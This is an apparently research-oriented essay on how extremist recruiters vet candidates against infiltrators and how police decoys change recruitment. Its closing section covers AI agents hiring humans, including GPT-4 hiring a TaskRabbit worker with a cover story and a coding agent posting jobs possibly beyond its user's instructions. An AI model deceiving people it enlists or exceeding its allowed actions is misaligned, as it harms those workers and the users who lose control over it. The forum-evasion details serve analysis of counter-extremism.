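Fighting abroad was the best evidence of commitment, and at least 38 of the 69 core members (55 percent) had done it. Volunteers usually spent their savings on the journey and damaged their job prospects, and they risked injury or disease. From about 1993 they also risked arrest when they came home. At least 14 of the 69 had been in prison. Police already knew these men, so recruiting them was dangerous, but the group apparently decided that their reliability was worth the risk.

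#### Probing and vouching

Veterans had no badge or uniform and few had visible scars, so recruiters had to identify them through conversation. Men who had been to the same war knew people and events that the news had never covered, had handled weapons that were uncommon in Saudi Arabia, and shared a culture of hymns, poems and old war stories. An impostor could learn some of this, but would find it hard to get everything right in front of people who had been there. The best way to learn it without leaving the country was to spend a lot of time with veterans, and the people who could do that were already their trusted relatives or friends.

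A candidate who had not fought could get in if a veteran vouched for him. The group's biographies of such members tend to explain why they had stayed at home, such as being too young, and list the fundraising or propaganda they had done instead. Paterson argues in *Trusting on Another's Say-So* that people who vouch for someone commit themselves to certain actions if things go wrong. This helps to explain why recruiters believed a veteran, who would have had to answer to his friends for a bad recommendation, whereas someone using an anonymous account can vouch for a candidate and then disappear.

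At least ten men came to the recruiters' attention by trying to reach the war in Iraq. At least three others had already prepared or carried out attacks of their own.

#### Costly induction

The group required more than a conversation before it let recruits take part in operations. In 2002 it invited recruits to secret meetings, one of which police raided that November. It also asked recruits for favours that would incriminate them, such as lending a car to a known militant. Most recruits expected the police to torture them if they were caught, so even a small favour carried a serious risk.

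By early 2003 the group had opened camps and safe houses where recruits lived full-time. Trainers and recruits spent much of their time singing, reciting poetry and telling stories, and the training was not physically hard. A recruit could show his sincerity by composing a poem or by weeping as he listened, and "weeper" was a title of honour. Hegghammer notes that weeping might seem at odds with fighting in another culture, so he doubts that anyone could write a universal list of good signs.

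### How far the Saudi evidence goes

Hegghammer studied one group in one country. None of its recruiters left a first-person account of how they chose people, so he had to infer their preferences mainly from who got in. Jihadist manuals are little help. One listed 14 qualities that a member should have but not how to recognise them. The group's biographies were propaganda, and the Saudi government used its interviews with prisoners to discredit the group. But Hegghammer had collected the material for an earlier study of why people joined, so he is unlikely to have selected it to suit his theory about recruiters.

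The 55 percent figure is weaker evidence of screening than it looks. Recruiters may have preferred veterans, but veterans may also have been keener to join or more likely to know a recruiter. A list of rejected candidates would help separate these explanations, but none exists. Veterans may also have made up a smaller share of ordinary members than of the best-known fighters, since experienced men tend to become leaders.

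The refusal of online offers is better evidence, because a lack of willing people can't explain why the group turned away volunteers who had asked to join. Its leaders may have feared that the police would trace them, but Hegghammer replies that they used the internet for nearly everything else. Unlike a propagandist, a recruiter for a local armed group eventually has to meet the volunteer or send him to someone who will.

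Later cases don't all follow the Saudi pattern. The Islamic State fighter who courted Anna Erelle's invented convert recruited openly on Facebook. His behaviour still fits the trust game quite well, because he faced less risk. He was out of reach of the French police, and he wanted her to come to him. The journey itself would have been hard-to-fake evidence of her sincerity.

### Two forums and their newcomers

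Extremist forums face a similar problem, although an infiltrator there is more likely to mock or report the members than to get them killed. In *Suspicion and Selection*, David and Risius (2025) compared how established members treat newcomers on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and incels.is, a forum for "incels", or involuntary celibates, many of whom blame women for their lack of romantic success.

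On incels.is, members test newcomers through hostility. *Between Suspicion and Selection* (David and Risius) describes how a newcomer's username stays grey until he has written 500 posts, while older members insult him. Several members said they did this to keep out infiltrators. Newcomers also have to learn unwritten rules. Hateful posts about women are normal, but when one recruit's post attacked the police, another member replied with an emoji that marked the recruit as a suspected federal agent. Members were kinder to people who knew the ideology well. For example, they moved one newcomer's collection of supposed scientific evidence to the forum's must-read section.

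Stormfront has newcomers introduce themselves in a special section, explain why they want to join, and study long threads on white supremacist doctrine. Some members suspect that many users are infiltrators, but they generally welcome anyone who follows the procedure and expresses the right views. They also insist that members be white and of European descent. When a man said he was an ethnic Albanian, they asked whether he was "racially white" and barred him after he posted a photograph of himself.

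Both filters turn away genuine recruits, and David and Risius attribute the difference between them to each forum's purpose. The incels want a refuge more than a movement, so they can tolerate driving sincere people away. When one newcomer feared that his university would expel him for threatening remarks about women, members abused him and urged him to harm himself. Stormfront's members want to convert as many white people as possible, so they consider hostility counterproductive once someone has passed the first checks. Their racial test still excludes people who share their politics, as the Albanian apparently did.

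Researchers can describe these filters by reading the forums, but they can't easily measure how well the filters work, because a successful infiltrator looks like any other member. There is good reason to doubt that they stop a patient infiltrator. *Why I Took the Blackpill* (2026) notes that anyone can read incels.is without an account. It collected many threads in which users tell how they came to accept the "blackpill", the belief that a man's romantic success depends on looks he can't change. An impostor could read these stories before writing his own, and look up the forum's slang in *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities* (2024).

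Writing 500 posts takes time, which probably deters people who want to cause trouble for an afternoon. The time is much less of an obstacle to a paid officer, and even less to one with software that drafts the posts.

The forums also complicate the trust game's assumption that a candidate is either genuine or an impostor. The lexicon study suggests that lonely newcomers may repeat extreme views they do not yet hold to keep their online friends, and later come to believe them. An undercover officer who posts hateful material to fit in may also encourage other newcomers to copy it.

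### A shared past, a body or a crime

Offline groups have often relied on what the psychologist Karsten Hundeide called "deep commitment", in which a newcomer does something that makes it hard to leave. In the extremist youth groups he studied, this included certain crimes. Islamic State pushed child soldiers to commit violence against their own families. David and Risius found that the two forums had no equivalent, and they attribute this to anonymity.

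Nearly all the stronger tests in the Saudi case required something that an anonymous account lacks. Some depended on a shared past, which let veterans check a man's stories or vouch for him. Others required him to be in a room or camp, where he could be watched and might be hurt. The incriminating favours required him to break the law or come close to it. Online, recruiters mostly have only words and pictures to judge, which an impostor can prepare in advance.

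A recruiter can try to do some of this screening remotely. He can ask for a photograph, as Stormfront's members did, but people who create fake fraud victims already generate selfies for them. He can look up a candidate's history, but Heiner García got past a North Korean recruiter by borrowing a real developer's profile. Privet Bot's request for a video of a practice firebombing came closer to a strong test because it required the candidate to act.

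Decoy recruits who get past a recruiter's questions may still fail with a group that requires them to have a friend's recommendation or commit a crime. Personas that operate only online will tend to meet the less careful recruiters and miss the groups with the strictest tests, which are often the most dangerous.

### The IRA's informer-hunters

Even these stronger tests can fail badly. The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, recruited in communities where people knew one another's families, and its members committed serious crimes together. It also had an Internal Security Unit. According to the interim report of Operation Kenova (2024), a police investigation, the unit vetted new recruits, looked for security breaches after failed operations, interrogated suspected informers, and killed or otherwise punished those an IRA "court martial" found guilty.

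A British Army agent codenamed Stakeknife worked inside this unit. The Irish Times' *Protecting Stakeknife seemed to outweigh protecting life of a victim* (2025) links the case to Freddie Scappaticci, the head of the unit, who died in 2023. The British government has long refused to confirm who the agent was. In February 2026 a parliamentary committee urged it to do so, according to The Irish Times.

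The British Army recruited Stakeknife in the late 1970s. Sir Iain Livingstone, who led the Kenova investigation in its last years, said in the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that Stakeknife was already well placed in the IRA by then and later rose through its command. He also joined the unit that was supposed to catch informers. If he was loyal when he joined the IRA, no check on his past could have exposed him, because he was not yet an informer. Vetting new recruits gives little protection against members who change sides later.

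He remained an agent for more than a decade. The PSNI, Northern Ireland's police force, says that he met his handlers about once a week and that investigators recovered 3,517 intelligence reports attributed to him. The Army paid him tens of thousands of pounds, and his handlers regularly flattered him.

Crime did not distinguish him from loyal members either. Operation Kenova's *Final Report* states that the files it sent to prosecutors implicated him in 14 murders and the abduction of another 15 people, though no court ever tried him for these crimes. Asking a member to commit a serious crime exposes an infiltrator only if his employer forbids it. British police guidance from 1969 limited informants to minor parts in crimes that others had planned, but it did not apply to the Army. His handlers twice flew him out on holiday when they knew the police wanted him for conspiracy to murder.

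Kenova found that the authorities failed "time and again" to act on the agent's reports, apparently because they put protecting him above saving people in danger. Jon Boutcher, who led the investigation before Livingstone, told the committee that IRA members had tortured and murdered other agents while the state protected this one. DW's *Britain's top IRA spy likely cost rather than saved lives* (2024) says the interim report rejected the belief that he had saved hundreds of lives and concluded that his work had probably led to more deaths than it prevented. Police who won't let a decoy recruit pass a test of this sort lose access, but they shouldn't want access on those terms.

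The unit also condemned people who had never informed on anyone. Operation Kenova established that some of the people the unit accused had not worked for the security forces. Some accusations grew out of rivalries within the IRA, and a few were made to get rid of the partner of someone having an affair. The IRA also routinely questioned people in the republican community after the police had arrested and released them, so an ordinary arrest could put someone in danger. The confessions are weak evidence because the unit extracted them through torture and false promises to stop it.

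Kenova concluded that the IRA often didn't care whether an accusation of informing was true. The number of people it killed therefore doesn't show how many informers it caught. It left many of the bodies in public to warn others against informing.

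## What happens when many recruits may be fake

Saturation is a state in which enough participants may be fake that recruiters change their behaviour. Most recruiters who fear infiltrators question candidates for longer, approach fewer people or stop recruiting strangers, though some responses are more drastic. The IRA, for example, killed people it suspected of informing. The number of decoys needed to reach saturation varies enormously, mainly because some recruiters risk prison when they meet a decoy while others lose only a few minutes.

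### How a fraudster chooses whom to pursue

Research on email fraud offers a simple way to calculate the effect of decoys. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, considers an attacker facing a large population in which only a few people would ever pay him. A recruiter has much the same problem, since most strangers will never join him and each conversation takes time. The model uses five quantities:

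- Density, *d*, is the share of people who are "viable", meaning that pursuing them would pay.
- Gain, *G*, is the attacker's net profit from a viable person.
- Cost, *C*, is what he loses by pursuing someone who is not viable.
- The true positive rate, *tp*, is the share of viable people he pursues.
- The false positive rate, *fp*, is the share of everyone else he pursues.

In a population of *N* people, his expected return is:

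*N* × [*d* × *tp* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *fp* × *C*]

The first term is what he earns from viable people, and the second is what he loses on the rest. If he pursues everybody, both rates equal 1, and he makes a profit only if *d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*). For example, if one person in 100 is viable, he has to earn more than 99 times as much from a success as he loses on a failure.

An attacker who can't meet that condition has to be selective. He scores people on whatever he can observe, such as where they live or work, and pursues those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold brings in more viable people, but each one comes with a growing number of useless contacts. He should stop when the next viable person is worth exactly as much as the failures that come with him. On a graph of *tp* against *fp*, that is the point where the slope of the curve equals:

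((1 − *d*)/*d*) × (*C*/*G*)

This slope gets steeper as viable people become rarer, so he has to raise his threshold and pursue fewer people. In Herley's example, an attacker gains nine times as much from a success as he loses from a failure, and his scores rank a viable person above a non-viable one 90 percent of the time.

| | One in 10 viable | One in 100 viable |
|---|---|---|
| Best slope | 1 | 11 |
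| Viable people he pursues | 81.8% | 34.0% |
| Non-viable people he pursues | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Share of the population he pursues | 24.6% | 1.63% |
| Share of the population he defrauds | 8.18% | 0.34% |

A tenfold fall in the density of viable targets cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24. The attacker judges people as well as before, but he has to leave most of the viable targets alone because picking them out costs too much.

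The same reasoning answers the question in Herley's title. A fraudster can email millions of people for almost nothing, but dealing with those who reply takes hours. An absurd story about a Nigerian fortune drives away sceptical people before he spends time on them.

Herley suggests turning this weakness against attackers by planting plausible targets who will never pay. He calculates that if the gain is 20 times the cost, cutting the density from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would reduce the number of victims 45-fold, and cutting it from one in 100,000 to one in a million would reduce the number 3,500-fold.

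Those reductions are harder to achieve than they sound, because diluting a population tenfold takes nine decoys for every real person. Operators need fewer decoys if theirs look more promising than an average stranger, since the attacker pursues only people above his threshold. In the table's second example, an attacker facing a million people would pursue about 16,300. If he kept the same threshold, wiping out his profit would take about 18,000 decoys that all passed it, which is more than the number of real people he would contact.

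Decoys could also slow an attacker's learning. He learns which signs matter by succeeding with viable people, so when they are rare, he has few successes to learn from. A small budget makes this worse. Herley shows that an attacker who gains 1,000 times the cost of a failure, and follows the most profitable strategy, still has a 37 percent chance of no success in his first 1,000 attempts. He might give up without knowing whether he was unlucky or had misjudged his chances.

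### When a decoy costs the recruiter more than time

Herley assumes that online attackers run a negligible risk of arrest, so in his model a decoy can only waste their time. A police decoy may also lead to a recruiter's arrest, which is much more damaging. The following example adds that risk to his model, using invented numbers.

Suppose a recruiter contacts everyone he can find. A share *v* of them are viable, and a share *q* are decoys that each cost him *L* in total, including any arrests or lost accounts. Everyone else costs him *C*. His average return per contact is:

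*vG* − (1 − *v* − *q*)*C* − *qL*

Suppose 2 percent of a recruiter's contacts are viable, and he gains 100 from each of them and loses 1 on each of the others. Without decoys, he gains an average of 1.02 per contact. If decoys only waste his time, his loss per decoy, *L*, is also 1, and replacing some of his useless contacts with decoys changes nothing. Operators would have to add slightly more decoys than there are real people to bring his average gain to zero. But if he loses 1,000 on each decoy, about one decoy per 1,000 contacts is enough.

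Automated messages bring *C* close to zero. The break-even share of decoys is then *vG*/*L*, or 0.2 percent when *L* is 1,000.

| Cost of a useless contact | Cost of a decoy | Share of decoys that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No share does, while 2% of contacts are viable |
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | No share does, while 2% of contacts are viable |
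| Near 0 | 100 | 2% |
| Near 0 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

A recruiter who sends thousands of messages at almost no cost therefore has little reason to care how many decoys answer, as long as none can expose him. Prolonging the conversation is pointless if software writes his replies. Only a decoy that leads to an arrest, a blocked payment or a closed network gives him a reason to stop.

The recruiter's loss per decoy, *L*, is an average over all decoys. If only one decoy in ten leads to an arrest, and the recruiter would give up 10,000 to avoid an arrest, *L* is about 1,000. A recruiter in a country that won't extradite him may face no risk of arrest, however well the police build their personas. Whoever ran Privet Bot, the Telegram account that offered a reporter's persona money for arson, seems to have been in this position.

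Recruiters can also screen candidates. A test that 60 percent of viable candidates but only 5 percent of decoys pass would raise the last figure in the table from 0.2 to 2.4 percent. A recruiter never sees the real share of decoys, so he acts on a guess. News of one arrest may raise that guess more than a hundred undetected personas would.

### Distrust on jihadist forums

If this reasoning is right, members of an infiltrated forum should stop doing things there that could put them in prison but continue activities that carry little risk. Hegghammer's *Interpersonal Trust on Jihadi Internet Forums* found roughly this pattern on Arabic-language forums between 2006 and 2011. Distrust was high and direct recruitment was rare, and trust declined further as policing increased. In 2014 supporters still used the forums, but mainly to share propaganda and argue about ideology.

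Readers could still trust the propaganda itself, even if they trusted nobody on the site, because established organisations vetted it and its video formats were hard to fake. Torres-Soriano explains in *The Dynamics of the Creation, Evolution, and Disappearance of Terrorist Internet Forums* that the Al Fajr Media Center distributed al-Qaeda's material to forums it had chosen, and readers treated its choice as a guarantee. This guarantee mattered more after forged statements had damaged the movement's credibility.

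Some trust between individuals also survived, which Hegghammer attributes to the forums' reputation systems and a few signs of sincerity that took a lot of time to produce.

In a talk reported by the Yale Daily News, Hegghammer said that distrust in the late 2000s had risen "to the point of paranoia" and that members were accusing one another more often. Agents posing as jihadists had drawn several well-known forum members into plots that ended in arrest, which alarmed the rest. Hegghammer thought that spreading distrust was a cost-effective policy because it was much cheaper than tracking everyone. According to the Jamestown Foundation, members considered Israel the biggest tracker of their forums and thought that almost every American intelligence agency was there too, with many Arabic speakers. They may well have overestimated the number of agents, but the belief would have deterred them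 just as effectively as if it were true.

Christopher Sullivan, a researcher in the audience, doubted that infiltration fully explained the distrust. He suggested comparing jihadist forums with other forums to see whether people online distrust one another anyway. Some evidence supports him, since members of incel and white supremacist forums also accuse newcomers of being infiltrators, though most have much less to fear from the police. But anonymity can't easily explain why trust fell over time, because the jihadists had been anonymous from the start.

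A more serious problem is that Hegghammer used open sources, but sensible recruiters work in private. For *The Hidden Face of Jihadist Internet Forum Management*, Torres-Soriano (2014) had a rare chance to look at private messages. Spanish police arrested Faisal Errai, who ran the Ansar al-Mujahideen forum, in August 2010. He later told them where he had hidden a memory card with backups of the site, including its users' private messages from November 2008 to January 2010. The forum had about 5,500 registered users.

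Errai was an active recruiter. Once he was satisfied that a candidate was genuine, he gave the candidate a route to Afghanistan, Chechnya or Somalia and the names of people who could introduce him to an armed group. He also connected people in Europe with others who had complementary skills, so that they could form teams to carry out attacks.

By Errai's account, recruiters had brought him in by stages. Preachers visited ordinary Arabic chat rooms about music and leisure and started arguments about what made a good Muslim. They steered anyone interested towards religious chat rooms they controlled, and later gave promising people usernames and passwords for the jihadist forums. A newcomer had therefore passed several informal checks before he could see anything sensitive.

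Musawi (2010), in *Cheering for Osama*, called the Arabic forums essential hubs for recruitment, which seems to contradict Hegghammer. Errai's messages suggest that both could be right, if a forum brought thousands of sympathisers together while a handful of trusted people did the dangerous work out of sight. Distrust would then have narrowed recruitment without ending it, and researchers reading public threads would have missed much of what remained. One forum is too little evidence to estimate how much they missed.

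### Separating infiltration from takedowns and arrests

Governments also arrested forum managers and attacked the forums' servers in these years, so a decline in trust alone doesn't show that fake members caused it. But these measures should have visibly different effects.

A takedown stops everyone at once, but members can carry on as before if the site returns. In May 2004 a cyberattack disabled Muntada al-Ansar, the forum that al-Qaeda in Iraq used for its propaganda, after the forum published a video of the beheading of the American Nicholas Berg. The forum soon returned and made visitors register. When it later disappeared for good, other forums took over its work. Terrorist groups learned to send each statement to several sites at once. In March 2012 several leading forums went offline together. PBS NewsHour's *Jihadi Chat Rooms Say C U L8R* reported this as a suspected intelligence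 operation. One of the largest forums, Shamukh, returned within weeks with a message denouncing "the enemies of Allah".

An arrest can do more lasting damage when a site depends on one person. Errai had begun to suspect that the police were investigating him but had not finished arranging a replacement. His forum closed after his arrest and stayed offline for seven months.

Infiltration should leave a forum open and busy while its members accuse one another and avoid risky subjects. Hegghammer's findings most resemble this pattern. A blackout alone would not explain why members kept sharing videos but stopped recruiting, because a blackout interrupts both.

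Takedowns and arrests can spread distrust even where there are no decoys, so their effects are hard to separate from those of infiltration. When a forum comes back after a takedown, its members can't be sure who is running it, and the CIA did reportedly help to run one jihadist site. After an arrest, people wonder who talked. Nobody has published a comparison of forums that faced similar takedowns but different levels of infiltration. The fairest reading is that policing as a whole made jihadists wary of recruiting in forums, and that undercover agents were an important part of that policing.

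The forums also lost users for reasons unrelated to the police. In 2013 and 2014 jihadist propaganda moved largely to Twitter, which was easier to use and reached far more people. A quarrel between Islamic State and Jabhat al-Nusra sped up the move, as each side sought an audience.

Islamic State then recruited foreigners openly on social media, even though its recruiters must have known that police and journalists were there too. This suggests that infiltration alone does not end online recruitment, and that recruiters also consider how much they could lose if a recruit is fake. A fighter in Syria who wrote to a fake convert in France wasted only an evening. The Saudi recruiters whom Hegghammer studied had far more to lose and avoided recruiting online.

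### Informants in the Ku Klux Klan

The FBI had tried to saturate an organisation with informants long before the internet. In 1964 it extended its secret COINTELPRO programme to the Ku Klux Klan. A year later its director, J. Edgar Hoover, told the White House that the Bureau had informants in all 14 Klan groups then active and in the leadership of seven. Agents wanted Klansmen to know that there were informants among them. They sent members thousands of postcards saying that someone knew who they were, which postmen and neighbours could also read.

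Klan membership fell steeply between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. Informants probably contributed, but Congress also held public hearings on the Klan, and Robert Shelton, who led its largest group, went to jail for refusing to hand over records. New civil rights laws had also ended much of the legal segregation that Klansmen were trying to preserve.

Federal courts also made it riskier for Klansmen to confide in an informant. They had risked little while southern juries refused to convict Klansmen of violence. Gary Thomas Rowe, an FBI informant in Alabama, was in the car when fellow Klansmen shot dead the civil rights worker Viola Liuzzo in March 1965. A state jury acquitted one of the men that October despite Rowe's testimony. In December a federal jury convicted three men of violating Liuzzo's civil rights, which showed other Klansmen that an informant could put them in prison.

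Rowe's case also shows the harm that can come with this sort of access. In May 1961 he warned the FBI that Klansmen planned to attack the Freedom Riders, activists who were challenging segregation on buses, when they reached Birmingham. Despite this precise early warning, the Bureau did not stop the attack, and Rowe took part in it.

### A party with informants in its leadership

Germany ran into a different problem when it tried to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a small far-right party. In early 2001, the federal government and both houses of parliament asked the Federal Constitutional Court to dissolve the party. A year later, the judges learned that a party official cited repeatedly in the applications was an informant for a state intelligence agency.

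According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Discontinuation of proceedings regarding the prohibition of the National Democratic Party* (2003), informants made up less than 15 percent of the party's leadership on each of the three dates it examined. Statewatch's *Racism and Facism; Germany; Informant scandal halts NPD ban* reported that at least one in seven leaders had worked for the secret services at some point. Even after the government had applied to ban the party, the agencies kept an informant in the national leadership and tried to recruit another leader.

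The NPD asked the court to stop the case. The court needed six votes to continue, but only four of the seven justices wanted to, so the case ended in March 2003 without a ruling on whether the party was unconstitutional.

The three justices who wanted to stop the case argued that people who owe loyalty to both the state and a party will inevitably influence the party, even unintentionally, so the court could no longer tell which of the party's statements were its own. The other four saw no sign that the state was steering the NPD and thought the court should hear the evidence before deciding how much informants had affected the party. Their approach seems better suited to finding out what happened, since a hearing might have shown that the party would have said the same things without informants. But it depended on intelligence agencies giving a full account of their informants, and the agencies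 had strong reasons not to give one.

The party also alleged that the informants had orders to stir up racial hatred and recruit violent neo-Nazis. The Irish Times' *Court blocks ban on NPD 'neo-Nazis'* reported that the interior minister, Otto Schily, rejected this and said his case would have stood up without the informants. The court never resolved the dispute.

Informants did not stop the NPD from growing, if that was what the agencies hoped. The party had more than 3,240 members in 1996 and 6,500 by 2001, by its own count. The model also helps explain this growth. Joining the NPD was legal, so an ordinary member who met an informant had little to lose, and the party had no need to turn away newcomers it could not vet.

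Before a second attempt to ban the NPD, the authorities withdrew their informants from the party's leadership. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) made a party's freedom from state interference a requirement for such cases. This time the court reached a decision, and it declined to ban the party because it was too weak to achieve its aims.

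### Germany's undercover accounts

Germany's domestic intelligence agencies, one federal and one for each of the 16 states, have since moved much of this work online. The Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Fake-Accounts beim Verfassungsschutz Berlin im Jahr 2026* (2026) records the Berlin government's statement in June 2026 that its agency used 413 covert accounts, including 83 on Instagram, 74 on Facebook, 37 each on X and TikTok, and 25 on Telegram. About 70 employees worked on them alongside other duties. Right-wing extremism was the largest target, followed by Islamism and other foreign-linked extremism. Brussels Signal's *German intelligence agents run hundreds of dubious fake accounts on social media* (2025) reported that Saxony's government had admitted to fake accounts numbering in the low hundreds.

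Those totals don't show how many accounts pose as possible recruits, or how many talk to anyone. Eighty-three accounts are far too few to saturate a platform like Instagram, which has millions of German users, but a few in one private chat group could make up much of the group's active membership. Berlin refused to name the smaller platforms on which it has accounts because they have so few users that extremists might work out which accounts are fake.

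Baden-Württemberg wouldn't publish any figures, and its interior ministry explained why in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Nutzung von Fake-Accounts in Chatgruppen durch das Landesamt für Verfassungsschutz Baden-Württemberg* (2025). If it did, the ministry expected the people being watched to move to other platforms, make entry harder (for instance with technical identity checks) and plant false information. This is a prediction by an agency with an interest in secrecy. Berlin has published its figures, so researchers could in principle check whether extremists there reacted.

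#### Agents who add to what they monitor

An account that never says anything extreme will look out of place in an extremist group. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Berichte über Fake-Accounts des Bundesamtes für Verfassungsschutz auf Social Media* (2022) includes a question to the federal government about press reports on this, asked by members of parliament from the far-right AfD, a party German agencies have themselves monitored. The question cites an unnamed agent who said that sharing other people's posts was not enough to be credible and that she had to write her own. She accepted that this strengthened people's views, but considered it her job to "feed" the scene. According to the same reports, agents could spread propaganda and sometimes commit offences such as incitement to hatred.

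These remarks call for some caution because the questioners had an obvious interest in them and took them from a newspaper's summary of an investigation by another newspaper, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The government neither confirmed nor denied them. It refused to say how many unlawful posts its agents had written, but said it designs covert measures so that they don't distort statistics or public debate. Baden-Württemberg said the law forbids its agency from founding or steering extremist groups and that it had created no chat groups since 2015. Berlin said it had created none since 2025.

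Agents can still do harm even if they are banned from founding groups. In a channel with 30 members, six might write nearly everything. If two of the six are agents from different agencies, a lonely 17-year-old who joins will see six active supporters of racist violence when there are only four. This can happen even if neither agent steers anyone. The agencies say they exchange information about their accounts, which should help them avoid encouraging one another, but the 17-year-old would still see six supporters.

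The accounts can also save lives. Another paper from the Deutscher Bundestag describes how a planned Islamist attack was discovered partly through a chat between a woman in Syria and an acquaintance in Germany who was working with the federal agency. Its officers took over the acquaintance's account and continued the conversation. The woman already trusted the person she thought she was writing to, so the officers did not have to post propaganda to build credibility. Taking over a trusted account avoids much of the harm that a new persona might do in a public group, though such opportunities are rare.

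### Closed channels and lone attackers

Recruiters who give up on an open forum don't necessarily give up recruiting. In *Online Extremism*, Winter, Neumann and colleagues trace a general movement of extremists from static websites and password-protected forums to social media and then to encrypted messaging. The neo-Nazi forum Iron March closed in November 2017, and six months later others launched Fascist Forge as its successor. The case shows how easily a forum can be replaced, but it doesn't show that infiltration caused the move, because nobody knows why Iron March closed.

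When recruiters move to a closed channel, their group becomes safer but loses potential members. A curious teenager can find a public forum with a search engine, but he needs an invitation to a private chat, and the people who can invite him may be the ones who fear decoys most. Police also have a harder time getting in, because a persona that could once just register now needs someone to vouch for it.

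Closed channels don't restore trust either. MEMRI (2024) reports that in January 2024 a user of a chat server run by Islamic State warned other supporters not to take technical advice from anonymous jihadists online. He had earlier claimed to have worked for the group's media operation in Raqqa. He told them to rely on scientific publications in English instead, since their enemies knew more about the subject than they did. His readers could not check his identity any more easily than they could check the identities of the people he was warning them about.

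Some extremists have responded to infiltration by advising supporters not to join anything. Louis Beam, a former Klan leader, promoted "leaderless resistance" in the 1980s and 1990s, arguing that the government could too easily penetrate an organisation with a chain of command. He wanted individuals and tiny cells to decide for themselves when to attack. Al-Qaeda's leaders in Saudi Arabia gave their online volunteers similar advice.

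It is harder to say how many attacks such advice has caused, because groups also call for lone attacks when their supporters can't travel or when they have lost the people and money to organise anything larger. Scholars disagreed for years over whether jihadism had become leaderless after 2001. Marc Sageman thought local groups had taken over, while Bruce Hoffman thought al-Qaeda still had considerable control. Torres-Soriano's evidence from the forums favours Hoffman, at least for propaganda. The leading sites looked like networks of independent enthusiasts but depended on formal terrorist groups for the material that attracted their users.

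Lone attackers usually have less training and fewer weapons than an organised cell, so driving people away from recruiters may reduce deaths even if some of those people later act alone. But lone attackers leave fewer messages for police to read. Someone who plans an attack by himself has no reason to contact a decoy recruit, and police may have to depend on a worried relative or a suspicious purchase to find him.

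## How AI systems have enlisted people so far

So far, AI systems have enlisted people mostly for errands such as delivering drinks. There is no public case of a misaligned AI building a network of human allies on its own initiative. Nearly all the recruiters that personas are known to have met were people. Even for "Privet Bot", the Telegram account that offered a reporter's persona money for arson, a person seems to have written most of the replies.

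In one early case, OpenAI's model GPT-4 hired a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit during a safety test to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a researcher had suggested and facilitated the model's actions. News reports made AI recruitment look more advanced than it was by describing a machine that had decided to hire a human and invented a cover story.

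### A marketplace where software can hire people

Agents can now place advertisements without that help. In February 2026 Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 task offers publicly visible on 20 February.

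Many offers sought more than one worker, and together they had places for 12,049 workers. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads on the site, but that was probably the number of places. RentAHuman claimed 539,000 registered workers, or about 45 for each place.

Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953 applications in total, but their figures for the separate posting channels add up to 29,953. The lower number also fits their reported rate of views turning into applications. Either way, a recruiter on the site would have had plenty of candidates, since the median offer drew 29.

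Two researchers independently judged whether each offer was relevant to security, disagreed on 24, and settled those by discussion. They sorted abusive offers into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Offers | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photograph a glacier and keep the location data |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create Gmail accounts in bulk |
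| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account (500 places) |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as someone else |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |

The median pay across all 303 offers, including the harmless ones, was $25 per worker. Some of the classifications seem too broad. The reconnaissance class includes seven offers from a system that paid people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and confirm facts like its opening hours. Other offers describe familiar crimes. The interview job closely resembles what a North Korean recruiter wanted from Heiner García, and it came through the ordinary website, which suggests a person posted it.

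### Who was doing the hiring

Of the 303 offers, 99 came through "programmatic" channels, which let software post directly to the site. Of those, 52 used an access key for the site's programming interface, and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside services.

A programmatic channel does not prove that an AI acted autonomously, so Mehta and Deshkumar looked for other signs of automation. One account posted 20 offers, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". Several accounts reused near-identical text. One system told workers to send their results to an internet address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that suggests nobody had read the offer. These signs are good evidence of software, but they don't show that a model decided to hire anyone, because a person could produce them all with a short script.

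The researchers describe misaligned autonomous agents as "partially observed" on the site, but their two examples don't support a claim that strong. In one, an agent called Clawdia asked for someone to bring a soft drink to a man at a particular door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes what is evidently the same offer, which begins "My human David needs someone to meet him", so the agent was apparently getting a Pepsi for its own user. In the other, an account called "Cursor Agent" advertised software and design work, apparently from inside a programmer's code editor. If the programmer didn't know, the agent had exceeded its instructions, but the work it offered was lawful.

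Workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. The site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 offers, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. The labels were more varied later, when YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings collected on 31 May, all but one or so from RentAHuman. Of these, 72 had an agent or bot label and 676 had a human one. The labels were unverified and came from users or the platform, and the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names. Posters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings.

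Neither study can therefore give a base rate for AI recruiters. YeckehZaare found that 75 percent of the listings labelled as posted by agents asked for physical action, compared with 45 percent of those labelled as posted by humans, but treated the difference as unconfirmed. Nearly a third of all listings asked workers to prove their identity, which would be difficult for a decoy recruit.

### What workers found

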